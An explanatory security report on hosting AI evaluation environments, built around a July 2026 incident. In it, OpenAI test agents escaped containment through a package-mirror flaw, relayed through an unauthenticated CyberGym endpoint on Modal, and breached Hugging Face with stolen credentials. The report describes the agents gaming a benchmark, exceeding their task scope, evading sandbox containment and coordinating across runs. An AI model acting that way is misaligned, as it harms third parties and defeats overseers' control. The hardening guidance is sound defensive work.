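# Access control and hardening for publicly hosted AI evaluation environments

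## What a hosted evaluation environment is and who runs it

An evaluation environment is the set of machines, networks and services in which an AI system attempts a test and receives a score. Companies, government institutes and university groups use them to learn what a model can do. Computer security tests now consist largely of practical tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and using it to take control of a machine. Many environments run on rented cloud computers, and some accept requests from the internet. Access control determines who may send those requests, and hardening limits the damage that a request, or the code it carries, can do.

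Older tests needed little of this. CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge, consists of 10,000 questions, and a catalogue entry, HyperAI's *CyberMetric Large Model Cybersecurity Evaluation Dataset*, gives its size as about one megabyte. The tester sends the questions to a model and compares the replies with an answer key. The model has no computer to act on, and an outsider who obtains the file gets only questions and answers. An agent is a language model coupled to software that lets it read files, run commands, look at the output and pick the next step, sometimes for hours. Testing an agent, by contrast, requires a computer for it to use, something for it to work on, and a way to check the result by running it.

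### One task from start to finish

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that make them crash. The projects had patched each vulnerability at least three months before it entered the benchmark.

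In the standard version of a task, the agent receives a description of one flaw (median 24 words) and the program's source code from before the fix (median 387,491 lines). It has to produce a single file that makes the program fail in the way described.

The agent works in a container, which has its own files and processes but shares the core of the host's operating system. A container used this way is a kind of sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep code away from other systems. In one run that Wang and colleagues trace, the agent searched the source code for the function named in the description and found a sample image in the right format. It then found that the machine lacked a tool for viewing the image's raw bytes and installed one. Its first test file had no effect, but a slightly altered one crashed the program.

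The model usually runs outside the environment. The Berkeley team ran its agents on one large server and called the models through interfaces that the vendors provided or the team hosted. At each step, the agent's software sends the model a record of what has happened so far and gets back the next command. An environment with no other outside connection therefore still needs this one, unless the model runs on the same premises.

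A container that needs a missing tool can download it directly from a public software registry or, more cautiously, from a package mirror, an internal service that supplies copies of public packages. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident at the model-hosting company Hugging Face describes an environment that used mirrors. Each run had its own container, which fetched packages from internal mirrors. This reduced direct contact with the internet and made the service more reliable. An allowlist similarly limits contact with the internet by permitting connections only to listed addresses. The software directory SourcePulse, in its project summary *cybergym by sunblaze-ucb*, lists an allowlist for agents' network access among CyberGym's features.

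Once the agent has a candidate file, it runs a small script that sends the file over the network to the scoring server. The server runs the vulnerable program on the file in a separate container and returns the output, and the agent can revise the file and try again. For the final score, the file must crash the old version of the program but not the patched one. The second condition rules out crashes caused by unrelated flaws. Wang and colleagues collected 759 files that crashed a patched version, and 35 of those still crashed the newest release, which led the team to nine previously unreported flaws. A scoring server's log of submissions can therefore contain files that trigger unpatched flaws.

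The last part is the store of answers. For each task, CyberGym has a reference file known to cause the crash, the patch, and the patched source code. The benchmark's easier settings give the agent some of this material. The answers can be stored separately from the rest of the environment. In July 2026, five datasets at Hugging Face contained solutions to CyberGym and its successor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

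In the CyberGym paper, the scoring server and the agents share one machine, with about 10 terabytes of disk for the tasks' software. As of April 2026, the commands in the project's public code repository, sunblaze-ucb's *CyberGym*, start the server so that it listens on every network connection the machine has. The example submission involves no login. A separate script for checking results uses a key, but the instructions print one in full, so an operator who copies them as written relies on a key that anyone can read.

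This design is reasonable on a single machine in a laboratory. Agents in containers reach the server over a virtual network, so they could not connect if the server accepted connections only from its own host. On a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, the same commands create an endpoint (a network address at which a service accepts requests) that responds to anyone. The instructions do not mention a firewall or the difference between the two cases. The open version lacks authentication (checking who is making a request) and authorisation (deciding what that user may do).

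*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) goes further than its predecessor, CyberGym, by requiring the agent to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are drawn from ordinary applications, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, and many of the application flaws come from CyberGym. The agent and the target run in separate containers, and a controller server resets the target on request. As in other capture-the-flag exercises, the target holds a secret string, the flag, which is freshly generated and which the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but for 90 of them it did not use the intended flaw.

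### Why these environments end up on the internet

One reason to host an evaluation environment on a shared server is that each team doesn't have to store its own copy. CyberGym's full server software takes up about 10 terabytes, and even the reduced version, without the tools for recompiling programs, takes up about 130 gigabytes.

Another reason to host an evaluation is computing power. A laptop can run a handful of containers, but a benchmark with a thousand tasks runs much faster with hundreds at once. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, an add-on for the UK government's evaluation software Inspect, runs each task in a rented cloud sandbox while the controlling program stays on the user's own machine, so the user doesn't have to run a cluster of servers. Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line, ran its experiments on the cloud service Modal because some of its tasks need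 graphics processors. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, works with Modal and at least seven other cloud services, so moving to the cloud can require changing only one option.

Teams spread over several places also want a service that all their programs can call. ms-enclave's *HTTP Server*, the manual for one such product, recommends this setup for distributed deployments. The manual's example command starts a server that accepts connections from any network, and the access key is optional.

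Public competitions also use hosted environments because entrants need comparable conditions. NovitaAI's *tb21-systems-security*, a set of tasks for a programming contest, lets entrants choose any agent and any model but requires them all to use the company's cloud sandbox and submit a link to their uploaded results. A shared leaderboard can evidently work without giving strangers access to anyone's scoring server. All of these reasons for hosting explain why an operator would rent cloud machines or accept remote connections, but none requires a server that accepts connections from everyone.

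### Why testers switch off the misuse filters

Commercial models usually run behind filters, often separate classifiers that block requests and replies that look like preparation for an attack. Evaluators often remove these filters for security tests, because otherwise they would mostly be measuring the filters. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks with the filters off, but none with OpenAI's default filters on and the standard prompt. Wang and colleagues report that the filters stopped the agent before it had run any commands in 88.2% of cases, and that in the rest it never got past exploring the environment.

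The second result shows what an ordinary customer can do with the model. It shows very little about what someone who got round the filter could do, which a developer needs to know to judge how strong the filter has to be. OpenAI gives this as its reason for testing without its production classifiers. Outside testers do the same. According to an OpenAI post on third-party evaluations, the UK's AI Security Institute ran exercises on a cyber range, a simulated network built for security practice, with the classifiers on OpenAI's models disabled.

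Models can still refuse requests after a filter is removed, because they also learn to refuse some requests during training. In the ExploitGym experiments, GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks. Evaluators can reduce these trained refusals too. In a statement of 21 July 2026, OpenAI described the models in its test as having "reduced cyber refusals" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

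The filters that distort the measurement also provide protection. Without them, an agent instructed to break into systems is restrained mainly by its environment's containment. A security test therefore needs stronger containment than an ordinary deployment of the same model.

### The five parties

An instance is a running copy of an evaluation environment, and a popular benchmark has many. Each instance can involve five parties. The benchmark author designs and publishes the tasks and software. The operator deploys the instance and controls its settings. The platform is the cloud company whose infrastructure the operator may use. The evaluator is the organisation that tests a model, and the model developer is the company or laboratory that built the model. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

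| Case | Benchmark author | Operator | Platform | Evaluator | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the CyberGym paper | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley | One large server | UC Berkeley | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, July 2026 | UC Berkeley and partners | OpenAI | OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| CyberGym instance on Modal, July 2026 | UC Berkeley | An unnamed customer of Modal | Modal | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

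The ExploitGym paper involves more overlapping roles than any row of the table. Its academic authors designed the benchmark, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors, and Anthropic ran some of the experiments on its own models. Google also built one of the tested models and rented out some of the machines.

At the other extreme, the parties may be strangers. Jingxuan He, a co-author of both benchmarks, told Bloomberg that many instances of CyberGym exist and that he did not know who had set up the one on Modal (*Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*, The Star). Anyone can download the software, so its authors have no list of operators to warn when something is wrong with it.

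### Getting in and getting out

Things can go wrong in two directions. Inbound risk is the risk that outsiders reach a service the operator meant for its own agents. They might use up its computing time, read the answers, tamper with the scores or run their own code. Running code is a greater concern here than for most web services, because an evaluation environment normally executes material that agents submit. A stranger who can reach the submission endpoint may therefore be able to run code without exploiting a flaw.

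Outbound risk is the risk that code inside the environment reaches systems outside the test's scope (the systems and actions the test permits). The code may have outbound access by design, as when a task requires browsing. It may also find an indirect route to the internet through a permitted service such as a package mirror. The AI Security Institute, describing its sandboxing tools, names accidental damage to infrastructure as the main present concern. It adds that it increasingly runs tests that measure the ability to escape the sandbox.

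Controls on what an agent can reach do little to limit who can reach the environment, and vice versa. A login page will not stop an agent already inside from abusing a package mirror, and a sealed container will not stop a stranger from sending it files. Both failures occurred in the July 2026 breach, in two environments run by different operators. OpenAI's agents got out of the first through its package mirror, then ran code in the second, which accepted calls from anyone.

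## The unprotected CyberGym application used in the July 2026 breach

The breach began during routine security evaluations, which OpenAI resumed on 7 July after repairing its Artifactory package mirror, which agents had already misused. Its researchers then started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on either GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, or a research model that it never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of them ran on the research model. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records, mostly with the help of other AI agents.

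Each agent was told to attack its target through one specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible on those terms, because a flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take control of it. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents with impossible tasks tended to look for a way to cheat, and the package mirror was one of the few services they could reach.

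### How the agents reached the internet

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page. The agents' containers had no direct internet connection, but the mirror did. OpenAI had rebuilt the mirror on 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses that day failed. The agents got through two days later by exploiting a previously unknown flaw that made the mirror forward requests it should have refused.

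Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on data the agents left in public, concludes that the agents could at first use this connection to load web pages but not to submit forms or send data. They got around this by chaining together public web tools, such as a service that takes screenshots of web pages. OpenAI's containers also could not contact Hugging Face directly, and Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face rejected some requests as coming from bots because they arrived from an OpenAI server. A computer elsewhere, with an ordinary internet connection and no visible link to OpenAI, would avoid both the limits on sending data and the difficulty of reaching Hugging Face.

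### What was wrong with the application

The agents found such a computer on 9 July. A Modal customer had deployed a CyberGym application there with an endpoint open to the internet. According to Modal, the application required no authentication and was designed to compile and run submitted code. Anyone who found the address could therefore run their own programs in the customer's container.

Modal says its customers can accept unauthenticated traffic to their sandboxes, but that this is "never the default". If so, the customer, or software it used, must have chosen the open setting. CyberGym's published instructions make it easy to choose that setting by mistake.

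The application's second weakness was its outbound network access, which was evidently broad. Neither Modal nor OpenAI has described the network settings, but the agents used the application to contact Hugging Face, other companies' APIs and public text-sharing sites. A server that only scores test files does not need such access. Without it, the agents could still have run code in the container, but they could hardly have used the application as a relay.

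OpenAI's statements leave some doubt about whether the agents needed a credential. In late July the company said that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services, one of which became an outbound relay. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports four accounts on four services. If the relay was the Modal application, as the description suggests, this conflicts with Modal's statement that the endpoint required no authentication. OpenAI's later technical report agrees with Modal, but its chronology also mentions a "CyberGym API key". OpenAI does not say what the key was for. It may be the one printed in CyberGym's public instructions, which an agent would not have needed to submit a file.

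The two companies also describe the code execution differently. Modal says the application was meant to run strangers' code, while OpenAI writes that its research model "exploited the application" to gain full control of the container. The published version of CyberGym accepts test files, not programs, so the customer may have changed the software, or Modal may have described it loosely. Either way, operators should treat a server that runs vulnerable programs on strangers' files as one that runs strangers' code, because a carefully made file can sometimes turn a crash into the ability to run commands.

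### How the agents used it

The agents' control of the container grew over a day. Three sources give different times for the first steps. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's interactive replay of the attack, begins in a third-party sandbox at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary by the software company Intelliway, puts the first confirmed execution of commands at 04:01. OpenAI's chronology puts it at 08:30.

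| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action in a third-party sandbox | Hugging Face |
| 9 July, 03:32 | An agent shares a key and instructions for attacking the application | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 04:01 | First confirmed execution of commands | Intelliway |
| 9 July, 08:30 | First confirmed code execution in the application | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 11:34 | Full control inside the container, limited to one command per submission | OpenAI |
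| 9 July, 20:16 | Two agents have continuous, interactive control | OpenAI |
| 12 July, 09:50 | A search of Hugging Face's stored datasets starts from the container | OpenAI |
| 12 July, 22:59 | The container is part of Hugging Face's private network | OpenAI |
| 13 July | Hugging Face contacts Modal to have the agents locked out | Wijk and colleagues |

The earlier time for the first execution is more plausible because, in OpenAI's own chronology, an agent already had working instructions at 03:32. OpenAI may have listed only what it could confirm from its own records. The two times differ by four and a half hours, but by either one the agents controlled the container well before they got into Hugging Face.

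Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of the container as "a control, staging and egress base for the entire campaign", meaning that the agents issued commands from it, kept files on it and sent traffic out through it. According to OpenAI, agents ran queries from the container with credentials they had found elsewhere, forwarded requests through temporary connections, and published results where other runs could collect them.

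On 12 July the agents used stolen credentials to enrol the container in Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved machines connect to the company's internal systems. Although an unrelated third party had rented the container, it was now part of the internal network, and the agents could use it to get past the restrictions around the company's source code. They downloaded code through this connection early the next morning.

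It is less clear whether the breach depended on the container. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents already had internet access through the package mirror and found the container more convenient. The agents also had substitutes for some of its functions. On 12 July, for example, they downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file to the container, then fetched the same file through OpenAI's mirror a few hours later. Closing the endpoint would have removed their best relay and probably slowed them down, but it would not have closed the route out of OpenAI's environment or fixed the flaws at Hugging Face.

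### The break-in at Hugging Face

Exposed credentials gave the agents a way to upload material to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found a public dataset containing working credentials that belonged to the site's users. OpenAI counted 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two in their account of the discovery. Either number was enough, because each credential let its holder add files to the site under someone else's name.

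Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, partly so that visitors can preview them. The machines that do this, called workers, had flaws in how they handled certain files. At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset prepared by an agent made a worker return private settings, including credentials. By 16:07, agents could run their own commands on a worker. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters.

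OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They altered code in one repository and opened a request to merge the change, but someone closed it and the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The only customer material the company later listed as accessed was a set of benchmark solutions.

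About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, a figure usually rounded to 17,600. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the count covers the actions "we were able to recover", and that they came from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, apparently the one on Modal. The true total is probably higher, because the count may leave out anything the agents did by other routes.

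The total also includes many actions outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 4,914 actions, 28% of the total, on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had access to any of the company's workers. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reports that most of the actions failed. The count is therefore a better measure of the agents' persistence than of the damage they did.

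The investigators disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face believes they were after the benchmark's reference solutions, and OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' written reasoning, in which many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Their explanation is therefore better supported for the agents who organised the attack, although the agents also downloaded solutions. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to pass a test and attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held something that would help.

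### Why Modal says its isolation held

Modal says that its platform "and isolation were not compromised in any way" and that no other customer's work was affected. The agents ran code in the customer's own container, inside the boundary that separates each customer's sandbox from the rest of the platform.

This is compatible with everything the agents did. Isolation of this kind stops code in one container from reaching the host machine or another customer's container. It does not restrict who can send code to the container or where the container can connect, and the customer's settings had left both open. The agents had full control inside a container on Modal, but there is no published report that they controlled the host machine.

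OpenAI agrees that the agents did not compromise the platform, but it relies partly on Modal's confirmation. Wijk and colleagues say the same in a footnote, although their investigation did not cover the extent of the security compromise. No outside party seems to have published a check of Modal's systems. Still, Modal's claim is plausible because the container already gave the agents the computing power and internet connection they were looking for, so they had little reason to attack the platform.

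Modal recommends that customers put authentication and an address allowlist in front of anything they expose, limit its outbound access to what it needs, and treat all submitted code as untrusted. Modal says it provides the authentication and network controls needed to do this. Its statement does not settle whether a platform is responsible for doing more than offering these controls.

### How the companies connected the two incidents

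Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Three days later, it disclosed the attack and attributed it to an autonomous agent system, but said it did not know which model was behind it. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face soon afterwards as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's technical report dates this to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates it to 16 July. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own models, even though earlier alerts had pointed to unusual behaviour in its test environment.

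A separate investigation revealed the connection. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside its research systems, and staff traced it to ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package mirror and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

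A week later, on 28 July, Reuters reported that the agents had compromised a Modal customer. Axios then connected the customer's application to CyberGym, citing an unnamed source. Modal declined to comment on that connection, but OpenAI's technical report has since confirmed it by referring to a CyberGym application hosted on Modal.

### What is still unknown

The most important missing detail is who operated the application. OpenAI's report refers only to a customer, Modal has not named the customer, and no later report appears to do so. CyberGym co-author Jingxuan He, who did not know who the operator was, told Bloomberg that whoever set up the instance had not done so securely.

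In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face says that OpenAI ran the ExploitGym evaluation on its own infrastructure and that the benchmark's maintainers had no part in operating it. This does not establish who ran the CyberGym application on Modal, which was a different environment.

Without the operator's account, the public record does not show what the instance was for, how long its endpoint had been open, whether anyone else had used it before 9 July, or whether the operator had any monitoring in place. The agents kept their access for about four days. The known intervention came from Hugging Face, which had traced an attack on its own systems to the container.

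## What counts as public exposure, and how common it is

A service is exposed when someone the operator did not mean to serve can both reach it and make it do something. A server that strangers can reach is not exposed if it rejects all their requests, and neither is one that would run anyone's code but accepts connections only from its own machine. The CyberGym application on Modal apparently met both conditions.

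Even a small action by a stranger can count as exposure, such as fetching a file, using up computing time or restoring a database to its starting state. The same server can be open for one action and closed for another, so it helps to check which actions are exposed as well as which machines. For instance, a leaderboard may be meant to let everyone read the scores but only registered entrants submit results. If strangers can submit results too, that action is exposed, even though the scores are meant to be public.

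Companies that scan the internet often use "exposure" more loosely, for any service they can see. This looser meaning is easier to measure because the scanner only has to get a reply. Censys, one such company, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026. It cautions that exposure in this sense does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*.

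### Publishing code, images and demonstrations

Publishing a benchmark's source code doesn't count as public exposure by this definition, because anyone who downloads the code runs it on their own machine and gains no connection to anyone else's. The same is true of a task image, which packages the software and files a task needs. WebArena tests agents on realistic websites, and images of the six sites in its revised version, WebArena-Verified, are on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. Someone who downloads the shopping site's image gets a private copy, and nothing they do to it affects anyone else's test. Published code and images can still reveal answers or default passwords, which make a running instance easier to misuse if someone finds it.

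In a deliberately open demonstration, strangers do connect to the publisher's machine. The WebArena project hosted copies of its sites "only for browsing purpose" and told evaluators to set up their own, according to its instructions as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *webarena*. This demonstration does not count as exposed, because the public is its intended audience and browsing is its intended use. It would become exposed if a visitor could also get into the shopping site's administration panel.

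Some operators may want strangers to run code. Axios reported that Hugging Face called the application on Modal a "public code-evaluation external sandbox". If its operator meant it to be public, it was open by design. A service opened on purpose does not count as exposed, but it can still be unsafe.

### Hard cases

An unlisted web address does not keep a service private. When a website gets an encryption certificate, the issuer normally records the site's name in public Certificate Transparency logs. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* explains how the security company Intruder searched these logs for names beginning with "ai" or "llm", along with names typical of popular AI products, and collected just over two million hosts. A machine without a name can also be found, because Censys scans the whole public IPv4 address space. A long random string in the address can work as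 a password, but only until someone pastes the link into a public document or a log records it.

A service is also exposed if it still accepts a default password printed in its documentation, because anyone can look that password up. Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026), a survey of deliberately vulnerable training software, covers 616 copies of Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA). Of these, 334 (54%) still accepted the default administrator login.

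A read-only demonstration site is usually fine, provided it really is read-only and the operator is content for everyone to read everything on it. Both conditions need checking, because a site that looks static may have a search function that uses a lot of computing power or an upload form that the designer forgot to remove, and its pages may include reference solutions that the operator wanted to keep private.

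A cache built for internal use is exposed if anyone can read it, though the harm depends on its contents. A cache of public software packages reveals little beyond which packages the team uses, but a cache of patched source code or submitted test files could reveal answers or unfixed flaws. Many caches also fetch files from elsewhere when they do not already hold them, so a stranger who can trigger a fetch can make the cache open outside connections as well as read its contents.

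An instance forgotten after a paper came out may have been properly exposed at first, when its operator opened it to co-authors or reviewers. Once they stopped using it, everyone who could still reach it became an unintended user, even though no setting had changed. Pentera gives the similar example of a training machine set up for a demonstration that is still running and reachable six months later.

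Forgotten instances also become less secure over time, as researchers discover flaws in software that no one is updating. When Marr's team sampled one AI tool, more than 90% of the copies had serious known flaws. A week later, someone had found another flaw that allowed outsiders to run code, and none of the copies had the fix. Censys could read the version number on 89% of the servers it saw running n8n, a program for automating office tasks, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw.

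### What the scans found

Pentera's study is the closest published parallel to a security benchmark because it covered deliberately vulnerable software. The company chose ten programs used for training, product demonstrations and practice attacks. It then searched Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for features that identify each program, such as its icon and page titles. The search returned more than 10,000 results. After removing duplicates, dead addresses and decoys set up by other researchers, Pentera had 1,926 live applications on 1,626 servers.

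Of those servers, 974 were on the three largest clouds, run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Pentera describes them as enterprise-owned, but students can rent machines from Amazon too, so hosting on these clouds is weak evidence of who ran them.

After the scan, Pentera ran known attacks against the cloud machines but did not test the other 652 servers. A cloud machine can have an identity with permissions in its owner's account, and code running on the machine can use those permissions. Pentera collected 109 distinct sets of credentials this way, many with far more access than a training exercise needs. One set came from a machine belonging to the security company Palo Alto Networks and gave full administrative control of a cloud account. The company replied that the account was an isolated one for training and held no sensitive data. At Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites,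 the credentials gave read access to hundreds of storage areas, though Pentera says it opened none of them. Both companies confirmed the problem and fixed it.

Attackers had already left material in about 20% of the 616 copies of DVWA, including cryptocurrency-mining software and hidden pages for controlling the server. One script restored itself if the owner deleted it. Pentera does not make clear whether the 616 include copies on servers it left untested. If they do, the real share was probably higher.

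That 20% can't be applied to AI benchmarks, because DVWA is well known and criminals can search for it by name, while a benchmark instance is rarer and may run for only a few days. The way teams treat such machines probably does carry over. Pentera found that organisations often leave test and training systems out of their monitoring and security scans because they consider them low-risk.

Intruder's study is broader and less closely related. It collected two million hosts, which had about one million exposed services. Marr does not date the work but compares it with a Cisco survey from September 2025. For several products, he reports how many instances were visible from the internet and how many a stranger could access.

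| Product | Use | Visible from the internet | Open without authentication | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running language models | 5,200+ | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Building AI agents | 300+ | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Building AI agents | 2,650+ | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | 12,000+ | 24 | 0.2% |

For Ollama, the test was to send "Hello" and see whether a model replied. A reply shows that a stranger can use the service, so the test measures exposure in the strict sense. Some of the servers passed requests on to commercial models, presumably at the owner's expense. Marr says the problem is growing, citing Cisco's earlier finding that 18% of such servers were open, but the two companies may have sampled servers differently.

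In the table, Open WebUI had more visible copies than the other three products combined, but the fewest that were open. The products' default settings probably explain much of the difference. Marr's team read the source code of some of the projects it had found open and saw that new installations had authentication turned off. It also found projects with fixed passwords in their setup examples, like the key printed in CyberGym's instructions.

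*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes the web server itself require credentials. The other 98% were not necessarily open to anyone, because many applications have their own login page or check a key instead.

Censys's July 2026 count of visible servers was 63% higher than its October 2025 count of 164,088. But n8n alone accounted for 113,926 of the servers, and the increase may be due more to the popularity of a few products than to operators becoming careless.

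Pentera sells security testing, Intruder sells exposure monitoring, Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems, and Mysterium sells private network connections, so readers have reason to be sceptical of how these companies characterise their findings. However, the two detailed studies describe their methods well enough for others to check. Neither Pentera nor Intruder counted AI benchmarks.

### Default settings in published benchmarks

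If defaults explain much of the difference between products, benchmark setup instructions deserve the same attention. WebArena and OSWorld, two widely used benchmarks for ordinary computer tasks, share some of CyberGym's open defaults.

Evaluators are meant to host WebArena's sites themselves. In the original instructions, whose latest news item dates from December 2024, the operator fills in an address for each site. PyPI's *WebArena benchmark for BrowserGym* describes version 0.13.2 of a package that connects the sites to BrowserGym, a framework for testing web agents. The example address on that page points to a machine with a public name on Microsoft's cloud. The package can trigger a full reset of the sites remotely, through a separate port (a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections). The page gives no advice on limiting who can connect, though the cloud's firewall may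 still block strangers from a machine with a public name.

WebArena-Verified is a clearer example of how an instance can end up open. ServiceNow's *Environments*, the setup guide for version 1.2.3, recommends a built-in command for starting each site but also gives commands for starting it directly with Docker, the standard software for running containers. The Docker commands publish two ports per site, one for the website and one for a service that controls it. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that publishing a port is "insecure by default", because the port becomes available to the outside world as well as to the host. Operators can prevent this by binding the port to the machine's local address, but ServiceNow's commands don't do this.

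The control service's port accepts connections from any network that can reach the host, unless a firewall blocks them. An operator could easily miss this because the guide's examples send requests to the service at "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, which may make it seem that only the local machine can connect. The name only determines where those requests go.

As of April 2026, ServiceNow's *Environment Control* describes a control service that can start, stop and reset a site over the network, and a web page with buttons for several of the same functions. ServiceNow added network control because some container services do not let users run commands inside a container. The description mentions no authentication. A stranger who reached the service could presumably reset a shop while an agent was halfway through an order, and the agent might then fail a task it would otherwise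 have passed. Outsiders could also spoil the results unintentionally, because the sites keep any changes visitors make. For the same reason, WebArena tells evaluators to restore the sites after each run of its 812 tasks.

The January 2026 edition of ServiceNow's *Environments* also prints a default administrator name and password for the shop, which an agent's browser can send with a request, skipping the login page. The same edition explains how to check that the forum's limits on frequent posting are gone. Both changes make sense in a private test, where a login page or posting limit would only hinder the agent, but on an exposed instance they remove two of the few obstacles a stranger would meet.

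OSWorld tests agents on whole desktop computers running as virtual machines. Its instructions for Amazon's cloud (*AWS*, as of March 2026) include an example configuration that gives each machine a public address. Its *FAQ*, which has cost estimates from April 2024, lists the username and password for the Ubuntu machines. A stranger with the address and these credentials could log in if the machine accepted the connection.

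Whether a public address exposes a machine depends on its security group, Amazon's name for the firewall rules attached to it. OSWorld's example attaches a security group, and the contents list in OSWorld's *Installation*, last updated on 28 January 2026, has separate entries for the rules on the virtual machines and on the computer that controls them. An operator can use a public address safely if the rules admit only the controlling computer. But if the operator opens the same ports to every address, perhaps to fix a connection problem, the only remaining protection is a published password.

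These instructions show how an instance could become exposed, but not how many are exposed. Many operators have probably run the same commands behind a university or company firewall, where the defaults do little harm.

### The missing count

Nobody appears to have published a count of exposed benchmark instances. The nearest figure is a count of exposed AI hacking tools by Shadowserver, an organisation that scans the internet for security problems. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports about 4,200 instances worldwide as of late November. These tools carry out attacks, whereas a benchmark supplies the targets and scores the results, so the figure cannot substitute for a count of exposed benchmarks.

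Researchers should be able to make a rough count of running copies of CyberGym, WebArena and OSWorld, because their code is public and Pentera showed that features visible in a program's public code can be used to recognise running copies. Establishing how many of those copies are exposed in the strict sense would be harder. Marr's team could test a language model with one harmless word, but testing a server that runs submitted code would mean running something on a stranger's machine without permission. Researchers might only be able to count the servers that reply, and a single scan would miss any instance that was online for only a weekend. For now, the CyberGym application on Modal seems to be the only exposed benchmark instance on the public record.

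## Controlling who can reach and use an environment

A service is no longer exposed once strangers can't reach it or can't make it do anything, and operators have controls for both. An incoming request first passes through the network controls, which are a private network or access gateway and then an address allowlist. Next come authentication, authorisation and input handling, which checks what the request contains. Limits on time, computing and spending then restrict what an accepted request can do. Operators need to combine these controls because each has a gap that another has to cover.

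### Private networks and access gateways

The surest way to keep strangers out is to give the service no public address. Users can connect through a VPN, or through an access gateway, a server that checks each visitor and forwards only approved requests. Internet scanners then can't find the service, and strangers can't exploit a flaw in its login page. Modal's Sandboxes, for example, are containers for untrusted code that accept no incoming connections by default, according to the company's *Networking and security*.

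A private network gives little protection against someone who has already got inside, so Rose's *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends protecting each resource separately instead of relying on where in the network a request comes from. The agents, for example, joined Hugging Face's VPN with a stolen key. According to OpenAI's chronology, they joined almost 27 hours after the theft, so a key valid for one day would have expired by then.

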